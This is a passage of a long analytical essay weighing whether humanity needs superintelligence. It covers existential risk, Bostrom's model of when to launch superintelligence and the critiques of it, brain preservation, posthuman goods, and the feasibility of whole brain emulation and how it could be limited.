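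Superintelligence might solve this problem by detecting and stopping attacks, but Nielsen thinks it would also make the problem worse. It could quickly find recipes that people might take centuries to discover, or never discover at all. Making one system refuse to help wouldn't be enough, because somebody else could build one that would help. He has the same worry about enhanced humans, since greater understanding can be used to destroy as well as to protect.

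So if the world is vulnerable, slow science has an advantage that the simple survival calculations leave out. A society that takes a century to discover a dangerous technology has time to build defences, which it may not have if the discovery takes a year. Scientists can also choose not to pursue dangerous research. Some of those who had been working towards mirror life recently published a warning in the journal *Science* and abandoned the work. Mirror bacteria were relatively easy to give up because they had few uses that anyone would miss. It would be much harder to give up a technology that was also the best treatment for cancer.

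### Institutions that could last

To stay safe for a million years, people would need rules that somebody enforced for that whole time. No human institution has lasted even one per cent as long. Officials die, their successors have different aims, and governments fall. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could reduce risk that far in the future.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI could change this. Computers can store many exact copies of an institution's goals and compare them to correct errors, and AI officials don't have to age or retire. An institution run by such systems might therefore pursue the same aims for millions of years. Their argument requires only AGI, so if they are right, the hardest part of existential security might be possible without superintelligence.

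But the distinction may not hold in practice. Shulman imagines trillions of aligned AGIs for every human. Even if none of them were smarter than a good detective, together they would easily count as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. A smaller force might be enough if it only had to inspect laboratories, data centres and weapons sites. Nobody knows how large it would have to be, or whether a few clever criminals could outwit it.

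Using AI to make the world safe also depends on several assumptions listed by Rethink Priorities. The AI must be capable enough to deal with every other danger, and it must defeat any misaligned AI, keep its goals indefinitely and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. There must also be no unforeseen fatal danger. If each of these five assumptions independently had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 24 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a very capable AI would be more likely to satisfy several of them. Even so, safety would be far from guaranteed, and most of the assumptions would be just as uncertain for superintelligence as for AGI.

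This stability would also be dangerous, because such an institution could enforce a dictator's wishes for as long as it could enforce a ban on biological weapons. Before making it permanent, people would need to decide who controls it and how they could change its rules.

### Would a future without AI be short and grim?

The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Rethink Priorities, expects the future to be "short and grim" if people never get AI. He thinks humanity will most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it doesn't, he expects economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions. He puts the chance that people will be dead or heading for that kind of decline within 100 years at more than 50 per cent, and the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He still favours short, carefully designed pauses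 in AI development.

These two numbers measure different things. Extinction is permanent, whereas countries often recover from poverty and bad government. A world that declined for two centuries and then recovered would have lost very little of its long-term potential. Low birth rates could slow science for a long time, but some groups would probably keep growing. Alexander's forecast therefore supports the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to survive only if it is based mostly on the risk from synthetic biology.

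Several known defences against pandemics don't require superintelligence. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can control the equipment for making it. Cities can test sewage for new diseases, and buildings can filter their air. Filters are especially promising because they remove even germs that nobody has identified, so defenders don't have to be cleverer than an attacker. Rich countries could do all of this today, although many governments did much less than they could have after Covid. These measures would do less against something that attacked crops or whole ecosystems.

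*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that rushing to build superintelligence is also a poor way to escape the danger. Nobody can make a disease that would kill everyone, because nobody understands biology well enough yet. The essay suggests that people might learn enough within a hundred years. If AI did a century of science in a decade, the danger would arrive by 2036, and governments would have far less time to prepare. Even if every AI refused to help with weapons, general progress in biology would bring the knowledge closer.

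Several readers reply that AI would speed up defences as well. People could also steer it towards monitoring and protection instead of speeding up all research equally. This reply is strong if governments and companies actually steer it this way, but filters take years to install, however quickly somebody designs them. The essay accepts that a superintelligence could eventually remove the danger, but says this would mean taking control of the world. The essay is therefore a good argument against hurrying, but not against the claim that humanity will need superintelligence in the end.

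Superintelligence is more plausibly necessary for safety than for medicine or spaceflight, because people can try again after a failed drug trial but not after extinction. Known methods could probably reduce the risk of extinction, perhaps from several per cent per century to a fraction of one per cent. That would give human science thousands of years. Lowering the risk another hundredfold and keeping it there would require institutions far more reliable than any people have built, and the most detailed proposals for those institutions all use very capable AI.

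### Keeping superintelligence unbuilt

A society that could do all this without superintelligence would have excellent science, cheap computing and probably many general AIs. It could almost certainly build superintelligence too, and would remain without it only as long as everyone kept choosing not to build it.

A ban on superintelligence would be about as hard to maintain as existential security. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each century would have only a 2 per cent chance of lasting 40,000 years. Limits on computing power would also get harder to enforce as chips improved and developers learned to train the same systems with less computation. A rule that today affects a few data centres might eventually have to cover ordinary home computers.

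Space settlement would make enforcement even harder. News of a forbidden project at Alpha Centauri would take years to reach Earth, and inspectors would probably need decades more to get there. Every settlement would therefore need its own trustworthy enforcers. Rendall hopes that isolated settlements would save humanity from other dangers, but they would also be the easiest places to build a superintelligence in secret.

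Nora Belrose warns in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing such a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Her warning is most serious for a ban meant to last forever, because each generation would have to give someone the power to search every computer. But a world that relied on superintelligent police would face a similar danger, and those police might be even harder to remove.

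A ban that ends after a few centuries need not lead to disaster. If researchers have learned by then how to build superintelligence safely, the ban will have lasted long enough, even if it ends because someone breaks it. A society that only wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a much easier task than one that wants to abstain forever.

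## What is lost if the same achievements come later?

People can probably defeat ageing and settle other stars without superintelligence if nothing destroys them first, but they would take much longer. How much the delay matters depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live, the loss from a million-year wait is tiny compared with the whole future. Delay matters more on a person-affecting view, because a wait of even fifty years could deprive most people now alive of their chance of a very long life.

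### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay. Including simulated people would raise the loss to about 10^29 lives per second, because one star could power roughly 10^25 simulated brains.

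Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the future or less, while extinction would lose all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it occurs and however many other people are alive. Bostrom thinks both can be relaxed a little. They can't be relaxed far, since anyone who discounts future welfare by even 1 per cent a year gives almost no weight to lives a million years away.

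### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Waiting also causes a permanent loss, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that ships or signals leaving now could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies. Each year about three of these galaxies move permanently out of reach, a loss of roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume. The first two rows of the table apply this rate to shorter delays, and the others are Ord's figures.

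| Delay before setting out | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 40,000 years | 0.0008% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Today's research force would need about 40,000 years to make technology ten times as productive. Waiting that long would lose fewer than one reachable galaxy in 100,000. Someone who wanted only to reach as many galaxies as possible shouldn't accept even an extra 0.001 per cent of existential risk to avoid the wait. Ord adds that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it increased the ships' speed by one part in five billion, or improved what people did in each galaxy by the same proportion.

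Even *Astronomical Waste* may overstate how much is lost through delay, because it counts uncollected starlight as lost lives. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. A civilisation that learned to use this energy would lose little by having let the starlight go uncollected. All these figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord accepts that a very different model would need a new analysis.

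The risk of a catastrophe during the wait matters much more than the delay itself. If that risk is 1 per cent per century, waiting one century loses as much of the expected future as delaying cosmic expansion by 50 million years. So on an impersonal view, speed has almost no value in itself. The case for superintelligence has to depend on whether it would help humanity survive or provide goods that people could never get without it.

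### A gamble for people now alive

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody now alive would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit, they would have strong reasons to want both safety and speed.

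His 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence begins with a much simpler choice, between launching immediately and never launching at all. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left. This is the world's life expectancy of about 73 minus its median age of a little over 30, rounded to the nearest ten. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation gives everyone 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when:

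(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares a launch to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will soon die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player has nothing to gain.

The threshold is this high because the calculation assumes superintelligence would add 1,360 years of life. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The calculation also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. If people discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, the threshold would be about 44 per cent.

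### Choosing the date

People could also launch later, after safety research has made success more likely. In Bostrom's fuller model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, while the risk from AI shrinks at a steady rate *k*. Life expectancy is highest if they launch when the risk has fallen to:

*x** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

*x** is about 19 per cent when the death rates are 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. If the risk is already lower than that, waiting loses more life than it saves. The table shows some of Bostrom's results.

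| Yearly fall in AI risk | Discount rate | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years | 93 years |
| 10% | None | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years | 17 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

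The published version has 14 years where this table has 31, a mistake that a reader spotted and that the formula confirms.

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves rapidly and usually pointless if it improves very slowly. Waiting longest makes sense when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. Discounting the future lengthens the wait because it makes the distant centuries less valuable, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before.

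Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first four months and 25 per cent for the following year. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for only a few months or a little over a year. But developers would have to stop just when the system was most valuable, and Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

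Better medicine would justify a longer pause. In one scenario, the AI risk starts at 80 per cent and the best pause is about 6 years. If ordinary death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 when AGI became possible, the best pause would grow to 18 years, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom says that even before the treatments exist, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most of them would expect to be alive then.

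The same formula gives a very different answer on an impersonal view, though this calculation is not Bostrom's. Here *m*₀ becomes the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, say 0.1 per cent, and *m*₁ becomes zero. If AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches just under 1 per cent, instead of 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, humanity should wait about 29 years, instead of 8 months.

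### If rejuvenation comes anyway

The 97 per cent threshold assumes that people now alive will never get rejuvenation without superintelligence. Bostrom discusses the possibility that they will, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. One reader commenting on the paper complained about the missing estimate, since Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail.

The following figures are not Bostrom's own but rework the simple model to add another route. Suppose people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by narrower AI, achieves full rejuvenation after *T* years. A share e^(−*T*/40) of them will still be alive, and each survivor will gain 1,360 years. Average remaining life without superintelligence is then 40 + 1,360 · e^(−*T*/40) years.

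| Rejuvenation by other means | Share still alive | Average years left without superintelligence | Launching now raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 61% | 865 | 38% |
| After 50 years | 29% | 430 | 69% |
| After 100 years | 8% | 152 | 89% |
| Never | 0% | 40 | 97% |

The thresholds are lower but still high. Even if rejuvenation were only 20 years away, launching immediately with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy. The threshold rises again when the arrival of rejuvenation is uncertain. If it had an even chance of arriving after 50 years and otherwise never arrived, the threshold would be 83 per cent.

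But superintelligence would also need time to develop and test treatments. If it took 5 years instead of 50, as in Amodei's compressed century, the threshold would be about 65 per cent. If it took 10 instead of 100, it would be about 86 per cent.

A constant death rate also leaves out the enormous difference in mortality between the young and the old. By the Gompertz formula for American men, a 10-year-old has about a 90 per cent chance of living another 50 years, a 40-year-old about 24 per cent and a 70-year-old almost none. If rejuvenation would arrive in 50 years anyway, the 10-year-old should accept a risk of no more than about 7 per cent to have superintelligence now, the 40-year-old no more than 73 per cent and the 70-year-old no more than 99 per cent.

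Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But his simple comparison between launching now and never launching makes the conflict look small, because even a child with 70 years left would gain from taking a 94 per cent risk. Most of the disagreement between generations appears only if people could also live for centuries without superintelligence.

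### Preserving the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an early superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people it was supposed to save, so they could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose a launch. They argue that the sick and the old have better odds with ordinary medicine and narrow AI, and with brain preservation if they die before cures arrive.

Brain preservation protects the brain's structure soon after death by cooling it to a very low temperature or treating it with chemicals. If that structure holds a person's memories and character, future doctors might be able to repair the brain, or a computer might be able to run a copy of it. Nobody has revived a preserved person, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain.

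This changes Bostrom's calculation, because a chance *c* of waking up to another 1,400 years adds 1,400 · *c* years to a preserved person's life expectancy without an immediate launch. Each percentage point of *c* therefore lowers the threshold by one point. A 10 per cent chance of revival would lower it from 97 to 87 per cent, and an even chance to 47 per cent.

Replying to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades. But hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles, including that a revived person would be cut off from their old life. Preservation is therefore a much better answer for a person who has arranged it than for the billions who haven't. If one person in a thousand were preserved, even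 guaranteed revival would lower the average threshold by just a tenth of a percentage point.

Bostrom expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily, though its progress so far has been slow. He hopes AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, and gives this as another reason for delaying any pause as long as possible.

### What people want besides long life

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that a superintelligence with the right goals could probably extend life enormously. His main objection is that Bostrom counts little except the length and quality of existing people's lives. Most people also care about what happens to the world after they die. Häggström suspects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom also offers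 no evidence that people would accept the risks in his tables.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in the discussion under Bostrom's paper that a person-affecting view could count existing people's wishes for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people who love their grandchildren may want to wait, while people who love their grandparents may want to hurry. This is a fair reply about families, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, which he said belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

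It is unclear how strong that wish is. One reader cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The same reader mentioned falling birth rates as a sign that people care mostly about those already alive. Another reader pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay safe for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on this than on benefits for living citizens, and leave large debts to later generations.

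Even modest concern for future people would considerably delay the best launch date. A third reader recalculated Bostrom's results assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

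The simple model also leaves out the value of humanity's survival. Average life expectancy would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, or if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, yet anyone who values humanity's survival should think the second is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group might be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not. That may explain some of the horror at the first launch, but it doesn't make the second more attractive.

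### Who gets to decide?

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a total ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want those families put in danger for a possible cure.

Bostrom answers that the patient presumably makes the final decision about an operation, and that analyzing the risks can still help whoever has to decide. But a heart patient risks only their own life, whereas a 70-year-old who voted to launch superintelligence would also risk the life of a 10-year-old who might have excellent reasons to wait. Majority consent would make the decision more legitimate but wouldn't remove this problem, because the people who voted against would face the same danger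 as everyone else.

Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to claim that his model shows a 97 per cent risk to be "acceptable", although the title of the table containing that figure uses the word. He suggests the person-affecting view could be one part of a more complex ethical view, and doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, although the model assumes someone does, and an attempt to delay it could drive the work into secret or military projects.

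Häggström calls the main disclaimer a "deniability clause". He dreads the paper reaching policymakers, worries that it will encourage Amodei to race ahead, and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. Bostrom states near the start of the paper and again in its conclusions that it leaves out the impersonal view, so Häggström's complaint is mainly about what Bostrom chose to study first. It doesn't show that the calculation is wrong for people who care only about their own survival and that of others now alive. Bostrom wrote in one of his replies that even for them, a much slower and more cautious approach would be better if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively.

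## Which goods could only superhuman minds provide?

Some goods may consist in the lives of superhuman minds, rather than in what those minds produce. A cure for ageing would be just as valuable if human researchers found it themselves. But if a theory of physics were too complicated for any person to follow, people could still use its predictions, while only a greater mind could understand it. Greater minds might also have experiences that no human brain can have, and friendships with other minds that can have them. If such goods make up much of what a future is worth, no amount of progress by ordinary people could replace them.

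### Bostrom's case

The narrator of Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is one of the reader's possible future selves. The letter asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or in a flash of insight, and how soon it faded. The narrator says that life in Utopia is far better than that moment, but that the reader would need new capacities to share it. The letter recommends a longer life, greater wellbeing and a more powerful mind, and only the last of these clearly requires superhuman intelligence.

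Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. But he counts people as posthuman if they greatly exceed today's limits in health, cognition or emotion. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for a thousand years would qualify, so both claims could be true in a world without superintelligence.

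To argue that some goods do need greater minds, he compares humans with other animals. Chimpanzees can't appreciate philosophy or a string quartet, and they don't know what they are missing. It would be a strange coincidence if human brains were just large enough to appreciate everything worth appreciating. This is a good reason to think that such goods exist, but we can't infer from it how valuable they are.

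*Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom's book about life once technology has made human work unnecessary, is more encouraging about ordinary minds. It suggests that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and ties to their culture and to one another. Humans already have all of these to some degree.

### Wanting what nobody can grasp

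One reply is that people have no clear reason to want something they can't understand. The philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices to deciding whether to become a vampire. Vampires may all say they love it, but the change could have altered what they care about, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence for someone who is still human. The narrator of Bostrom's letter is also biased, since it will exist only if it persuades the reader. Andy Miah, who wrote back in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), feared that his answer might make his correspondent less likely to exist.

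Defenders of Bostrom can point out that a five-year-old can't understand adult love or higher mathematics but still has good reason to grow up. But children can learn about adulthood from adults who were once children, and nobody has yet become superhuman and can tell us what it is like. People could partly fix this by enhancing themselves in small steps, with each group describing its life to people slightly less enhanced. That would take generations, but it would give people better grounds for choosing than they have now.

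Another reply is that people wouldn't survive the change. If someone's present memories and concerns made up only a millionth of a new mind, that mind might be a successor rather than the same person. Bostrom answers that people survive growing up, and that a slow enough change might preserve identity in the same way. Survival matters to someone who wants a better life for themselves, but on an impersonal view a newly created superhuman mind would be just as valuable as a transformed human one.

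The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects that what is valuable for one kind of being may not be valuable for another. If he is right, humans lose nothing by going without posthuman goods, just as a chimpanzee loses nothing by going without philosophy. This is plausible as a claim about what benefits people now alive, but less convincing as a claim about the whole future. A universe in which only chimpanzees had ever lived would seem to lack something important, even if no chimpanzee missed it.

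### How many lives?

Much of the future's value may depend on how many people live in it. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimates that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, they would live 10^18 years in total. Biological people spread across the reachable universe could live at least 10^34 years. If most minds ran on computers instead, he puts the minimum at 10^54 years, a hundred billion billion times as many.

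The last figure seems to contain an error. Bostrom derives it from 10^71 computer operations, which would allow only 10^17 operations per year of life, but his earlier work assumes that a brain needs about 10^17 operations per *second*. The table's corrections, which are not Bostrom's own, account for this and add a more demanding estimate of what a brain needs, 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, from a detailed model of neurons.

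| Future | Years of life |
|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^18 |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10^34 |
| Emulated people, as published | 10^54 |
| Emulated people, at 10^17 operations per second | 3 × 10^46 |
| Emulated people, at 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second | 2 × 10^44 |

Even the lowest figure for emulated people is about 20 billion times the biological one. So if all years of life count equally, nearly all of the achievable value depends on whether people can live as computer programs and whether those programs would be conscious. If they weren't conscious, the last three rows would contain no lives.

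### What an emulation requires

Whole brain emulation, which means running a brain as a computer program, has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

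Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of how its neurons behave, and a computer model that combines the two. For small animals, mapping is the most advanced of the three. In September 2026 an international team published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

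Recording the activity of neurons is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the most recorded in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300, is roughly half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply what they learned to a scan of a human brain.

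Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has. But they inferred the wiring from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show individual connections, so their model is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any particular person's.

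The startup Eon Systems claimed more. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a model based on a fly's wiring was controlling a virtual body with 91 per cent behavioural accuracy. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply on Substack, explains that the brain model only issued commands such as "go forward". Software that could already make the body walk and groom did the rest, and replacing the brain model with a few simple rules would have produced much the same video.

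Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated vary widely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) forecasts a working digital twin of the human brain in about twenty years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks tens of billions of dollars might produce a convincing emulation by the late 2040s, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median forecast for a human emulation was around 2125. The neuroscientists gave a median chance of about 40 per cent that the structure of a well-preserved brain contains enough information to emulate it. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a model of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is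 feasible or useful.

Learning may be the hardest part of a brain to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online memo whose rough calculations come partly from Claude, notes that most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed. Such an emulation might behave normally for a few minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories, so it could hardly live a human life. If the learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulated person might change over time like someone on a strong drug.

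Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains instead of copying one person. That would disappoint anyone hoping to escape death through emulation, but it wouldn't reduce the number of good lives emulations could live.

None of this work seems to require superintelligence. The memo argues that emulation will probably arrive too late to help with the transition to advanced AI, but a society that had given up superintelligence could spend centuries developing emulation. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory staff, which is smaller than some scientific projects that countries already run.

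### When would emulations become superintelligent?

An emulation of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would be no cleverer than that person. In principle, then, humanity could give up superintelligence and keep nearly all of the larger number of lives. In practice, this would depend on how the ban treats computers. The memo estimates that an efficient emulation would need up to 10^18 operations per second. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits training to 10^24 operations, which an emulation that learned as people do would pass in under two weeks at the top of that range. The treaty would therefore have to specify whether a person's ordinary learning counts as training.

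Speed is the easiest way for an emulation to become superintelligent. A team of emulated scientists running 1,000 times faster than normal could do a century of thinking in about five weeks, which would make each of them a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Today's hardware couldn't run them that fast. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, mostly for their memory, and could run at up to about five times human speed. All the chips have to exchange signals after every step of the calculation, and at 1,000 times human speed each step would last a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the machine would have to be far more compact than a data centre. Better engineering could remove this limit, so people shouldn't rely on it for long.

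Even with a speed limit, the computation in Bostrom's estimate would support roughly the same number of years of life. A thousand emulations at normal speed live as many years between them as one emulation running 1,000 times faster, and they need about the same amount of computation. They do need much more memory, because each has to store its own brain.

Limiting the number of emulations is more difficult. A million copies of one brilliant engineer, sharing the same goals and trusting one another completely, might far outperform any existing organisation and so be a collective superintelligence. But a limit on the total number of emulations would rule out the lives that made emulation attractive. It would also be arbitrary, since a galaxy full of biological people could achieve far more than today's humanity, and few people would call that a superintelligence. The limit should therefore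 apply to how many minds work under one direction, and how closely they work together. Today's largest companies employ around two million people, so a limit of about that size would not allow organisations much larger than those that already exist. Copies of the same mind would need a lower limit, because they could cooperate much better than strangers do.

Society would also have to restrict changes to the emulations themselves. Programmers could experiment on a copy, add new brain areas or link several minds together, and restore the original if something went wrong. Raising an emulation's intelligence this way would be much quicker than waiting for genetically enhanced children to grow up.

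Existing proposals set the limit in the wrong place. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 operations per second would let one emulation run at 7 to about 300 times human speed, depending on how much computation a brain needs. A better rule would limit how fast an emulation runs relative to a human, and inspectors would have to check the size and coordination of groups separately. Such rules would be harder to enforce than an ordinary ban on superintelligence, because any of billions of emulations might want to think faster.

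### How much of the future's value is at stake?

If value is measured only in years of human life, giving up superhuman minds would lose nothing as long as emulation was allowed, but banning emulation too would lose nearly everything. Other measures of value give very different answers, as these invented examples show.

| How value is measured | Loss with ordinary emulations | Loss with biological people only |
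|---|---|---|
| Number of years lived | None | Nearly all |
| Total wellbeing, if a superhuman life is 100 times better but takes 10 times the computing | 90% | Nearly all |
| Sum of ten equal goods, regardless of numbers, if one needs superhuman minds | 10% | 10% |
| Product of the same ten goods, if ordinary minds can achieve half of one | 50% | 50% |

The second row depends on how much wellbeing a mind gets from each unit of computing. If a superhuman life were 100 times better but took 1,000 times the computing, ordinary emulations would produce more wellbeing on the same computer, and nothing would be lost by forgoing superhuman minds. Greater intelligence also might not be the best way to increase wellbeing. An emulated person with ordinary intelligence and an unusually happy temperament might get more joy from the same computer than a genius would.

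The last row follows MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that the parts of a good future multiply together. Taken to an extreme, this would mean that a future without superhuman understanding would be worth nothing, however happy its people were. That is very hard to believe, because it would also make all of human history worthless. Giving ordinary understanding partial credit avoids this result, but nobody knows how much credit it deserves.

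Even a small chance that superhuman goods matter a great deal is a strong reason not to give them up permanently. Suppose the second row has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that giving up these goods would lose nothing if it is wrong. Giving them up permanently would then lose 9 per cent of the achievable value on average. On an impersonal view, that is roughly ten thousand times the loss from waiting 40,000 years, ignoring the risk of a catastrophe during the wait.
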